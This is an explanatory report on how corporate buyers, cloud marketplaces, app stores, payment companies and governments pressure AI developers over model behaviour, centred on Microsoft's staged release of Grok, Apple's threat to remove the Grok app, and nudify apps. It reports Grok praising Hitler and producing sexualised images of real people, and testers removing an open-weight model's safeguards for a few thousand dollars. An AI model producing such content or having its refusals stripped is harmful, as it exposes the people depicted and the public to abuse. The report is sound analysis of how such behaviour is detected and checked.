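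Opet wanted suppliers to put security ahead of new features, switch on protections by default and provide "continuous, demonstrable evidence that controls are working effectively" instead of yearly compliance checks. Opet also criticised suppliers for hiding their dependence on other suppliers, a criticism that would apply to a vendor that conceals whose model it uses. Opet urged other customers to reject risky ways of connecting outside software to their systems until better ones were available.

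JPMorgan's suppliers had suffered several security incidents in the previous three years, and the bank had already cut itself off from some of the compromised ones. This makes the demands more credible than a questionnaire that every supplier passes.

In the letter, Opet treats AI as another way for attackers to get into the bank. His example is an AI service that reads employees' email to organise their calendars. An attacker who took over the service could read the email too. He does not discuss whether the AI gives good advice or makes up meetings.

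Buckley (2025), in *Infrastructure for Trust*, an article for the British trade association techUK, reported from Opet's letter that JPMorgan now required suppliers to document their training data, model development and fairness assessments. The letter contains no such demand. The bank sets out detailed terms for suppliers in a separate document, revised at the end of 2025 (JPMorganChase, *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements*, 2025), and may ask for more there than it did in the letter.

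### When there is no supplier to press

Other large companies have adopted models without ever paying their developers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China spent seven months investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, published on 20 November 2026, they found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

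The report has a clear political purpose. Both committee chairs are Republicans, and they announced it under the title "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models" (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). They want the government to support an American alternative and to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. They also consulted leading AI developers, some of which compete with Chinese developers. Their account of what the three companies use is more reliable than what they say about Beijing's intentions, because it draws on the companies' own records and written answers.

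*Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, summarises roughly the first 20 pages of the House document. It reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash authorised 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 on running each of them. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one.

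DoorDash's engineers tried out models and the company approved a list, so some checking did take place. Airbnb ran Qwen on the computers of US-based service providers, which dealt with the most familiar worry, that customers' messages would reach the model's developer. A downloaded model doesn't need to send messages there, and a cautious security team may even prefer one for that reason. A business can therefore easily address the main concern in the questionnaires while using a model whose behaviour nobody outside its developer has examined.

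Developers often don't publish safety results for their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine of those had one by launch. The developers may have run other tests in private, but a business such as Airbnb or DoorDash that wanted to know how one of these models behaved would usually have had to test it itself.

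DoorDash would also have had little leverage over Alibaba, Qwen's developer. If DoorDash stopped using Qwen over unsafe answers, Alibaba would lose no revenue from it and might not notice. DoorDash would have no contract to enforce and no account manager to call. It could retrain its own copy without anyone's permission, but everyone else would still download the original.

This may change if the developers start charging. The House committees report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The committee chairs see this as a trap for businesses that depend on the models, but paying customers with negotiated contracts could at least complain to the developer.

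Businesses that buy products built on AI may not know that the underlying model is Chinese. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified it. To find out before then, a business buying Cursor would have had to ask about the underlying model, as Purdue does, and get an honest answer.

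Pressure from buyers can do even less to reduce severe risk here. The committees cite an assessment of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer. The model can build working cyberattacks by itself, and for an estimated $4,400, testers cut its refusal rate for dangerous requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Even if every corporate customer had insisted on stronger safeguards, anyone with the downloaded model and a few thousand dollars could have removed them. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall likewise treats the spread of these models as showing the limits of safeguards that developers control.

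In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, says companies will "as always" ignore security and safety to save money. That is overstated for security, which takes up much of companies' questionnaires. It is closer to the truth that companies ignore how models behave, though three companies chosen because they used Chinese models can't show how many others considered one and declined.

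### Models that businesses turned down

In the best-known cases, companies refused to use AI tools because they worried about confidential data. In May 2023, Samsung barred employees from using ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices after engineers had pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. Samsung was worried about where the code would end up, not about the quality of ChatGPT's answers.

Microsoft came closer to refusing a model for its behaviour. Its president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate committee in May 2025 that Microsoft did not let employees use the app from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He was concerned that the app might send data to China and that Chinese propaganda might influence its answers.

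Businesses may reject models over output safety more often than the public record suggests. A company whose trial goes badly can choose another product and has little reason to announce the decision or explain it to the developer. Patel advises companies to consider a developer's reputation when they choose a model, since a scandal at the developer could damage everyone who builds on its work.

Microsoft changed a DeepSeek model itself instead of asking DeepSeek to do it. It offered the open-weight model R1 on its own cloud while keeping DeepSeek's app off its employees' devices, and Smith told the senators that Microsoft had altered R1 to remove harmful side effects. People who used DeepSeek's app did not get the altered version.

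## How do cloud marketplaces screen the models they sell?

Microsoft could alter R1 for its customers because it ran a copy of the model on Foundry, its marketplace for AI models. Amazon's equivalent is Bedrock, and Google's is Model Garden. These marketplaces give developers access to thousands of companies that already have a contract and a billing account with the cloud provider, so the provider can ask more of developers than an online shop can. Microsoft has published much about how it uses that advantage, including unusually blunt warnings about Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI.

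### From request to retirement

Microsoft's Foundry catalogue lists more than 1,900 models, and any customer can propose another by filling in a form. Microsoft says in its guide to the catalogue that it reviews the models it sells itself against its own standards for responsible AI. Outside companies and volunteers supply the vast majority of the catalogue, and they typically validate their own models. Microsoft states in a note on safety testing that these models, which it only lists, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it names Anthropic's among them.

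| | Models Microsoft sells | Models Microsoft only lists |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Grok | Claude, open models from the sharing site Hugging Face |
| Who checks safety before listing | Microsoft | Usually the developer alone |
| Whose terms apply | Microsoft's, sometimes with the developer's added | The developer's |
| Who helps when something breaks | Microsoft | Usually the developer, though Microsoft does for Claude |

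A business could easily miss this difference, because Microsoft's name is on the marketplace and the invoice in both cases. A buyer who sees a safety warning on Grok and none on Claude might conclude that Microsoft tested both.

Microsoft describes how it reviews its own releases in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Employees answer a few factual questions about an AI product, and software uses the answers to select the requirements that apply. Specialists advise on the release, and a central red team attacks the newest and most consequential technologies. Nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through pre-release review between July 2025 and June 2026, and the red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. These totals don't separate other developers' models from Microsoft's own products, so they don't show how many outside models Microsoft tested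 or rejected. The models in the report's case studies, such as the image generator MAI-Image-2, are Microsoft's own.

Some screening checks models for tampering rather than bad behaviour. Microsoft scans prominent models for malware and hidden backdoors before release, and runs them without a live connection to their developers, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*. Google says that for Model Garden it scans partners' model files to confirm that they are genuine, and blocks models from Hugging Face that a scanner has flagged as unsafe. These scans protect the customer's computers and data, but a model can pass all of them and still give abusive answers.

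Once a model is on sale, cloud providers focus much of their policing on customers, as AWS does when it scans Bedrock traffic. A business that uses Grok on Foundry must follow xAI's acceptable use policy, which Microsoft gives xAI the right to enforce. Microsoft's guide describes the routine removal of older models as newer versions replace them, but it sets out no procedure for withdrawing a model that turns out to be dangerous.

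### What the default filters catch

Microsoft filters the text of most language models that it runs on its own servers and rents out by the request. The filter looks for hate, sexual material, violence and self-harm. Microsoft sets it to block text rated medium severity or worse, and images rated low severity or worse.

These categories cover the replies that would embarrass a company most, but not an invented refund policy, like the one Air Canada's chatbot made up, or working code for a cyberattack.

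Customers can switch off Microsoft's default filter when they first set up a model, or later with a toggle. If they connect to the model through an interface other than Microsoft's standard one, or run it on machines they rent, the filter runs only if they add it. Bedrock customers have to configure their own filters. Microsoft's default therefore protects the users of businesses that never think about filtering, who may need protection most.

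But a filter does not make two models equally safe. If one model produces 10 hateful replies in 100,000 and another produces 40, a filter that catches 80% of them would still let through two from the first model and eight from the second.

### Grok 4 and the summer of 2025

Grok had a poor record before Grok 4. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Grok engaged in Holocaust denial and repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with each user's message. On 19 May, Microsoft added Grok 3 to its marketplace, then called Azure AI Foundry (*Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry*, 2025).

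On 8 July, the Grok chatbot on Musk's social network X praised Hitler, called itself MechaHitler and attacked someone over a Jewish-sounding surname. According to eWeek, xAI launched Grok 4 the next day.

Most of what is known about Microsoft's reaction comes from *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (Warren, 2025), a Verge report based on unnamed people familiar with the company's plans. They said that Grok's outputs on X alarmed Microsoft just as it was preparing to offer Grok 4, and that its red team tested the model throughout July. One of them called some of the early test reports "very ugly". Microsoft was planning a private preview for a handful of customers instead of a general release. It would not give Warren a statement from a named spokesperson.

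That was much slower than Microsoft's earlier pace. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had pushed staff to add DeepSeek's R1 unusually fast and then to add Grok 3 in time for the company's May conference, where Musk appeared in Nadella's keynote. Microsoft also offers most new OpenAI models on the day they come out.

Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all Foundry customers on 29 September, 82 days after xAI launched it. In *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* (2025), Microsoft said it had worked closely with xAI over the previous month "to enhance responsible design", had run safety tests and compliance checks on the model, and had turned on its content filter by default. It did not mention Hitler or the unfavourable test reports. It directed customers to the model card, the catalogue page that describes the model and its limits.

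The card, Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025), was much less favorable than the announcement. Microsoft reported that its tests had found the model "less aligned than other models" that it sells directly. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored worse on tests of safety and of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Microsoft warned that its filter might not cover every kind of harm the model could produce, and told customers to run their own tests before using the model in a product.

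The anonymous account is fairly consistent with the official one. Microsoft never confirmed the "very ugly" reports or explained the delay, but its published finding is what one would expect if the early results had been bad.

### Was it the model or the wrapping?

The changes customers could see were all outside the model: a filter, a warning and advice to write safety instructions into their own system prompts. None of these would have helped someone who used Grok 4 through X or bought it directly from xAI.

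Microsoft's phrase about responsible design could also mean that xAI retrained the model, and in the same announcement Microsoft promised to "continue to harden the model". Microsoft did not publish results from the same tests on the July and September versions, which would be needed to tell whether the model had changed. The card gives the original launch date of 9 July and describes a model that was still worse than the models listed alongside it, so if Microsoft did get xAI to fix something, many problems remained.

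It is also unclear how far a fault in the model caused the scandal on X. An expert told NPR that changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content, and that models don't precisely understand their system prompts. A business on Foundry writes its own system prompt, so it wouldn't have inherited the instructions used on X. But businesses write clumsy instructions too, so a model that starts praising Hitler after a clumsy change to its instructions is worrying to build on.

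Later versions offer a better test, because xAI had time to train new models with Microsoft's findings in hand.

| Model | What Microsoft reported | Safeguards besides the ordinary filter |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Less aligned than other models it sells directly | Advice to add safety instructions |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | May carry more risk than other models on Azure | A safety prompt that customers can't disable |
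| Grok 4.20 | The card repeats the finding about Grok 4.1 | The card repeats the description of Grok 4.1's prompt |
| Grok 4.3 | Less safe than other models it sells directly | Customers must use safety instructions as well as the filter |

Microsoft introduced the compulsory prompt in February 2026, when it also declared Grok 4 "generally available", meaning it considered the model ready for companies to use at scale (Moneypenny (2026), in *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*). The prompt is a stronger safeguard than a filter that can be turned off, but it doesn't change the model itself and applies only to Microsoft's copy.

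A buyer may learn little from a model card, as the next one shows. Microsoft's *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* (2026) covers the model that Microsoft launched in April as Grok 4.20, but its warning names Grok 4.1, so a customer can't tell whether Microsoft found the same problem in the new model or copied the old text. Microsoft sold the model even though eight entries on the card, including the one for a public summary of the training data, say only that the provider has not supplied the information.

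The warning for Grok 4.3 is the harshest. Microsoft reported in its model card, *grok-4.3*, "significantly higher jailbreak success rates" than for other models and said that the safeguards it requires "will probably not mitigate all the risks". Microsoft had previously advised customers to use a filter and safety instructions, but it now requires them to use both. The card lists no conditions for xAI, though xAI may have accepted some privately.

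Microsoft compares Grok with other models, so Grok could have become safer without closing the gap if the others improved just as fast. xAI reports that Grok 4.20 refuses harmful requests more accurately and is more honest than earlier versions. Even so, after nearly a year of published criticism from a major distributor, Grok had not caught up with the other models in the same marketplace.

It also did not keep other distributors away. AWS began offering xAI's models on 15 June 2026, starting with Grok 4.3. In *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026), AWS recommended the model for customer support and research into case law, among other uses. An online shop could therefore find the model recommended for its chatbot on one cloud and described on another as unusually likely to produce hateful or sexual content.

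Grok 4.6 reached cloud marketplaces quickly. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) announced the model on 19 August 2026. SpaceXAI is a new trading name for xAI. A week later, xAI's *Grok 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) announced it on Microsoft's marketplace, where it is still labelled a preview. AWS's catalogue page for the company's models, *xAI*, already lists Grok 4.7.

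### Microsoft's safety ranking

Buyers can also consult a ranking instead of reading model cards. In June 2025, a month before Grok's outburst, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, Sarah Bird, told the Financial Times that the company would add safety to a leaderboard that already compared models in other ways (PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety*). Microsoft uses three public benchmarks that measure quite different things.

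HarmBench consists of harmful requests, such as requests for help with cybercrime or harassment, and some that would breach copyright. The score is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = harmful requests fulfilled ÷ harmful requests made

A model that fulfils 10 of 200 such requests scores 5%, and lower is better.

ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognise hateful statements about 13 minority groups, including subtle ones. Microsoft reports an F1 score, which combines precision (P, the share of flagged sentences that really are toxic) with recall (R, the share of toxic sentences that the model flags):

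F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Suppose a model reads 100 toxic sentences and 100 harmless ones, and flags 90 of the toxic ones and 30 of the harmless ones. Its precision is 90/120, or 0.75, its recall is 0.9, and its F1 score is about 0.82. These scores are useful to a business that wants a model to moderate comments, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the model will write hateful comments itself. They are therefore less relevant to a case like Grok's, because its users on X were not asking it to label anything.

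The third benchmark, WMDP, tests knowledge that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. It is the only one of the three that deals mainly with severe risk, and a high score is a bad sign. But it doesn't test whether a model will help an attacker, so a knowledgeable model that always refuses could look more dangerous than an ignorant one that always tries to help.

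Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety products and so has an interest in finding gaps, points out that the HarmBench test uses direct requests without an attack strategy. Real attackers rephrase a refused request, disguise it as fiction or split it into harmless-looking parts. Microsoft has since published jailbreak results for at least Grok 4.3, which partly fills this gap. None of the three benchmarks tests whether a model invents facts, treats job applicants fairly or deletes the wrong files when it works as an agent.

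Microsoft responds to such gaps by telling customers to test models themselves, and it sells a tool for doing so. The tool uses one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o to write hostile prompts and another to grade the replies. Microsoft acknowledges that the tool's questions about hate cover only some groups defined by gender, race, ancestry, ethnicity or nationality, and none defined by religion. A company that used it to check whether Grok still produced antisemitic replies might well get a clean result because the test included few prompts that would elicit them.

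There is no good public evidence that customers choose models by their safety scores. Microsoft could check, because it knows what each customer buys and when it published each score, but it has said little on the subject. Moneypenny wrote that interest in Grok and use of it had "continued to build" in the five months after Microsoft published its warning. She gave no figures and was promoting the product, but her account suggests that the warning didn't stop demand from growing. Microsoft still describes the leaderboards as a preview feature and advises against relying on them for products in use.

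### Reasons to keep selling

A cloud company earns money whenever a customer uses a model, whether the answers are good or bad. Microsoft priced Grok 4 at $5.50 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $27.50 per million output tokens, with the filter included. If it had refused the model, it would have lost those sales and possibly the customer's other business. According to Warren, Microsoft also wants to host everyone's models, and each refusal would let AWS offer a model that Microsoft lacks. Amazon did add Grok 4.3.

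Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have put billions of dollars into Anthropic, and all three train models of their own. They therefore screen products that compete with ones they own or part-own, which gives them reason to go easy on some developers and hard on others. Microsoft could have been biased for or against Grok. Warren noted in *Microsoft is now hosting xAI's Grok 3 models* that hosting Musk's models might anger OpenAI, and Musk had named Microsoft as a defendant in his lawsuit against OpenAI. A sceptic could dismiss Microsoft's warnings as an attack on a rival of OpenAI.

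That explanation is hard to reconcile with the evidence, because Nadella was eager to host Grok 3 and each warning made it harder for Microsoft to sell the models in its own catalogue. xAI or anyone else can rerun public benchmarks, so favouritism is also easier to catch in a ranking built on them than in the July red-team reports, which nobody outside the two companies can check. The more troubling gap is that Microsoft, which agreed to invest in Anthropic in late 2025, offers Claude on Foundry without evaluating it.

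No major cloud appears to have announced that it refused or removed a foundation model because of what the model said to users, though a quiet refusal might not be publicly known. The nearest known case is Grok 4's 82-day delay, during which Foundry's ordinary customers could not rent the model from Microsoft, while xAI continued to sell it to everyone else.

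## Have app stores and payment companies made developers change their products?

Apple put more pressure on xAI than any cloud company is known to have done. In January 2026 it rejected updates to the Grok app and threatened to remove the app from the App Store because people were using Grok to make sexual images of real people without their consent. xAI changed the app and Apple let it stay.

xAI makes both the Grok app and the model behind it, so Apple's demand went straight to the model's developer. Many other AI apps come from companies that build on someone else's model. A store that rejects one of those puts pressure on the app maker, which may or may not pass it on.

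### What the stores require

Apple reviews every app before listing it, and reviews updates too. Its *App Review Guidelines* require the app maker to submit a finished version with a working login for the reviewer and a description of every new feature. If Apple rejects the app, the maker can fix the problem and resubmit, argue with the reviewers or appeal. Apple can also remove an app after listing it. For serious or repeated dishonesty, it can remove all of the maker's apps and expel the maker from its developer programme.

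Two of Apple's rules apply most directly to a case like Grok's. Rule 1.1 bars overtly sexual material and anything "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" or "just plain creepy". Rule 1.2 requires apps that carry users' content to filter it, give users a way to report it, and block abusive accounts. Neither rule sets a standard for an AI model, such as a share of harmful requests that it must refuse. To explain where the limit is, Apple quotes a Supreme Court justice's remark about pornography, "I'll know it when I see it".

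Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, has a policy for AI called *AI-Generated Content*. It requires apps that generate content to prevent material that exploits children or helps users deceive people. Users must be able to report offensive output without leaving the app, and the app maker should use their reports to improve its filters. Google holds the app maker responsible for what the app generates, so an app maker that rents its model has a reason to complain to the model's developer or add a filter.

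Both stores have difficulty reviewing AI apps because the model usually runs on the company's own servers and gives varying answers. A reviewer who asks for 20 pictures sees only those 20, and the company can change the model the next day without sending the store anything.

### Grok in January 2026

Around the start of 2026, people on X began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok often did. The New York Times estimated that Grok produced millions of sexualised images within days, according to a headline cited in a letter to Apple from Senator Ossoff's office (2026).

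Late on Thursday 8 January, X limited image generation to paying subscribers, according to The Record's *Lawmakers call on app stores to remove Grok, X over sexualized deepfakes*. The next day, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok until Elon Musk dealt with the problem. In their letter, which Wyden's office quoted in *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, they warned that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claims "in public and in court" that app stores are safer than direct downloads.

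Apple said nothing publicly. It replied to the senators on 30 January, and NBC News obtained the letter and reported on it in April. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* gives the order of events in Apple's account:

1. Apple found that both X and Grok broke its rules, contacted the two teams and demanded a plan for moderating content.
2. xAI submitted an update. Apple rejected it because the "changes didn't go far enough".
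3. Apple reviewed new versions of both apps. It decided that X had largely fixed its violations but that Grok had not.
4. Apple rejected the Grok version and warned that it could remove the app.
5. After more discussion, Apple approved a later version of Grok as substantially improved.

Apple gave no dates for these steps in the passages that news outlets have published. All five took place within about three weeks after the senators' letter, unless Apple had contacted xAI before the letter arrived.

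The senators made the same demand of Google, but what Google did about Grok is not publicly known. When NBC's story appeared, iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* noted that Google had not shared any reply. Google Play was still offering Grok in January, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*. Google may have pressed xAI privately, as Apple did, but nobody has published evidence of it.

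### How much credit does Apple deserve?

The evidence is too weak to call Apple "the instigator of the changes" to Grok, as MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* does. Apple wrote its account for senators who had accused it of ignoring the problem, so it had good reason to emphasise its own part. In the same weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California opened investigations.

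Some of xAI's changes look more like responses to governments than to Apple. In January, xAI limited the editing of pictures of real people and blocked some image generation in certain countries. A threat from a national regulator would explain why the block applied only in some countries. Apple's content rules would not, because they don't vary by country in that way.

Apple's account is still credible on the main point. It is specific, even noting that X had passed a review that Grok failed. In a statement after NBC's story, X listed its safeguards, including prompt filters and frequent model updates, but did not dispute that Apple had rejected the app. Apple probably deserves credit for pushing xAI beyond its first fix, though several governments were already pressing the company to fix the problem.

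The fix was incomplete. NBC found in April that far fewer sexualised images from Grok were appearing on X, but that Grok could still make similar ones when users reworded their requests. Apple's approval also covered only the app. iPhone users can open Grok's website in Safari, and Apple doesn't review what people make there. Neither company has published enough to show whether xAI changed the model or its filters for everyone, which would have benefited web users too, or changed only the app.

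Apple's threat did not lead to a public warning either, so parents who looked up Grok in the App Store in January had no way of knowing that Apple had judged it to be breaking the rules. Microsoft, by contrast, warned its customers about Grok 4 in the model card.

### Why xAI took the threat seriously

The harm was unusually easy to see. Anyone could find the images on X, identify the women in them and show them to a senator, and Apple didn't need a specialist to judge them unacceptable. The rule was vague, but this case left little room for argument because Apple bans pornography and many countries outlaw sexual images of children.

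xAI also could not easily replace Apple, because in most countries the App Store is the only ordinary way to put an app on an iPhone. Even before removing Grok, Apple could put pressure on xAI by rejecting an update, which would keep new features from users. Apple normally lets bug fixes through despite other violations, but not when the violations involve legal or safety problems. By contrast, when Microsoft delayed Grok 4, xAI kept selling the model directly to businesses.

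Apple has less control in Europe and Japan, where iPhone owners can get apps from other marketplaces. Apple checks those apps against a shorter list of rules. The February 2026 edition of that list left out the ban on pornography and the rule on users' content, so a marketplace with looser standards could have carried an app that Apple had removed from its own store.

Apple may have negotiated in private and given xAI several chances partly because Musk's companies were already suing it for allegedly suppressing apps such as Grok in the App Store. Removing Grok would have given them a new grievance to bring to court. They moved to drop the case only in September 2026, according to Bonk (2026), in *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved to dismiss their lawsuit*.

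The senators contrasted this patience with the quick removal of apps for reporting sightings of immigration officers. Apple removed ICEBlock, and both Apple and Google removed a similar app, Red Dot. The senators attributed the removals to pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. iDrop News' *Is Apple's 'Safe' App Store a Myth?* points out that ICEBlock had been in the App Store for at least three months when Apple removed it. But its removal suggests that Apple will act against a well-known app when a government wants it to, even if the app isn't producing anything illegal.

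The same threat would do much less to reduce severe risks. If Grok could help a skilled attacker break into a power company, no pictures would spread on X and no victim would know to complain. An App Store reviewer would be unlikely to find the problem, and the attacker could use the website instead of the app.

In June 2026 Apple wrote much of what it had done to xAI into its general rules. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) reports that an app maker with content violations must now have a plan to comply. Apple can remove the app until the maker shows improvement, and can remove it immediately if the violations are egregious or repeated.

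### "Nudify" apps

While Apple was negotiating with xAI, it was also selling apps made for the same abuse. These "nudify" apps use AI to remove the clothes from a photograph of a real person. Both stores ban them, but the Tech Transparency Project, an American campaign group that investigates technology companies, found them in both stores three times in 2026.

| Report | What the group found | Apple | Google |
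|---|---|---|---|
| January | Nudify apps in the stores | 47 | 55 |
| April | Nudify apps, some of which the stores' own searches and advertisements promoted | 18 | 20 |
| October | Apps with such features that test accounts of 13-year-olds could download | 135 across both stores | |

The figures show that many such apps got past both companies' reviewers, but not whether the problem grew or shrank, because the reports covered different things.

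The April findings are the hardest to excuse. An employee could have found the same apps by typing "nudify" into the search box. *TTP Report* (2026), from the group's parent organisation, Campaign for Accountability, says that the stores' autocomplete often suggested new searches for such apps. In three of the searches on Apple's store, the top result was an advertisement for a nudify app, according to 404 Media, and Apple sells and places those advertisements.

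Money is only a partial explanation. The apps in the April report had 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue, according to Android Authority (2026). If the stores had taken a 30% commission on all of it, they would have earned about $37 million together, which is very little for companies that large. In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, the campaigner Sherman (2026) puts the stores' revenue from nudify apps much higher, at $3.9 billion. But Sherman counts Grok as a nudify app, and people pay for Grok for many other reasons.

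Three senators wrote to Apple, Google and Meta in November about the October report. Apple answered that it had removed 28 of the apps before receiving the report and had acted immediately against others that broke its rules. It also objected that the researchers had used older software without its newest protections for children, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026). Even if this is all true, Apple had missed the remaining apps until an outside group found them.

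Some app makers deceive app store reviewers. In early November, WIRED described a network of more than 400 apps and websites, many of them presented as language lessons or fitness coaches. In *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, Tsai (2026) quotes WIRED's explanation that a downloaded app contacts a server, which determines whether the app shows its harmless version or its explicit one. Arriving through an advertisement on Meta's platforms appears to be one trigger for the explicit version. A reviewer who opens the app directly could therefore test it at length and see only the harmless version.

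Apple had tried to deal with such tricks on 16 October by adding nonconsensual intimate images to rule 1.2 and introducing a new rule, 2.5.19, against apps that hide a function until after approval. The penalties include expulsion from the developer programme (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*). But Apple had already banned hidden features and threatened to expel anyone who tricked its reviewers. Tsai, who makes Mac software, argues that stricter wording can't help because Apple can catch this kind of deception only after it has happened.

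The new text is also weaker than Apple's announcement of it. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) compares the two. Apple announced that apps must "proactively prevent and remove" AI intimate images. The rule itself lists the images among the challenges these apps present, repeats the old list of safeguards and makes app makers responsible for removing violations.

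xAI had more to lose from removal than the makers of the nudify apps did. It has a famous brand and wants to keep Grok in the App Store for years. An anonymous company that publishes dozens of disguised apps a week can lose several of them and carry on, so the threat of removal gives it little reason to change its products. Removal also has no effect on the developer of the model inside such an app. If the app uses an open-weight image model, the model's developer may not know that the app exists.

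### Civitai and the card companies

A website doesn't need Apple's approval, but if it charges customers it usually needs a company to process their card payments. That need became a problem in 2025 for Civitai, an American site where people share AI image models and the pictures they make with them. Much of what it hosts is small add-on files that adapt an open-weight model to a certain style or subject. Until that spring, the site allowed files that reproduced a real person's face, and people could combine such a file with a sexually explicit model to make fake pornography of that person.

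In April 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content and tightened its rules on explicit images of real people. Its card processor still dropped it the following month. Civitai told users that the processor did not want to support a site with explicit AI-generated material, even if lawful and moderated. Civitai stopped taking cards and looked for processors that specialise in riskier businesses.

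On 23 May, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, sexual or not. It told users that the specialist payment companies required this before they would continue talks. It also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed four days earlier. That act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, real or AI-generated, without their consent. It might eventually have led to some restrictions, but it didn't require a ban on ordinary portraits. The payment companies' demand better explains the ban's breadth and timing.

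This is a clearer case than Grok of a private business forcing an AI company to change what it offers, since Civitai named the demand while complying. The change was also large, because Civitai was one of the main places to find such files. But the change did not make the underlying image models safer. The payment companies made their demands of the platform, not the models' developers, and people who had already downloaded the files could keep using them. Users soon reposted thousands of the banned files on Hugging Face.

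Many artists and civil liberties groups object that card companies use this power against lawful material. Civitai's ban covered a cartoon of a president as well as fake pornography of a schoolteacher. Objections grew in July 2025, when the game stores Steam and itch.io removed or hid large numbers of adult games after an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, complained to payment companies. Mastercard responded that it had not assessed any game and allows all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, said payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage its brand. Because the rule is so vague, processors that fear breaking it have a reason to refuse anything doubtful.

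Many American officials want payment companies to do more. The month after the dispute over games, 47 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to leading technology and financial companies demanding decisive action against nonconsensual sexual material, according to Sherman. The two positions are compatible if payment companies act only against images of people who have not consented. But the companies would then have to distinguish those images from legal pornography, and refusing the whole site is cheaper.

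App makers have a similar complaint about Apple. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review, says he deliberately kept the rules vague so reviewers could judge new kinds of apps. In a post that Tsai quotes, he describes the maker of an AI photo app whose account Apple closed for manipulative or misleading behaviour. Apple didn't cite a specific app, date or screenshot in its notice. Shoemaker argues that vague rules are fair only if Apple tells the app maker what it found. An app maker that Apple expels can appeal to Apple, but an artist on Civitai has no contract with the card processor and nobody there to appeal to.

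## What happens when the customer is a government?

A government can write a purchase contract itself and make its terms override the supplier's. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates standing contracts that other federal agencies buy from. Since 19 October 2026, GSA has had a clause for AI, GSAR 552.239-7001, which gives agencies some rights over a model's behaviour that OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard contracts don't offer. But GSA's first draft of the clause would also have made suppliers drop some of their own safety limits.

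### Three versions of one clause

GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, on 6 March 2026. It would have barred an AI system from refusing a request because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or of the AI company behind it. The law firm Baker Botts explained in *GSA's New AI Clause* that the draft targeted the layer around the model, including system prompts, safety filters and restrictions on use, and would not force anyone to retrain a model.

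The firm also noticed a contradiction in the draft, which also required truthful answers. Developers make models refuse some questions because the models can't answer them reliably, so a supplier that removed those refusals might have broken the truthfulness rule.

GSA dropped the ban on refusals in its second draft, published on 17 June. It also dropped a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose", according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Accounts of the final text don't mention either provision being restored.

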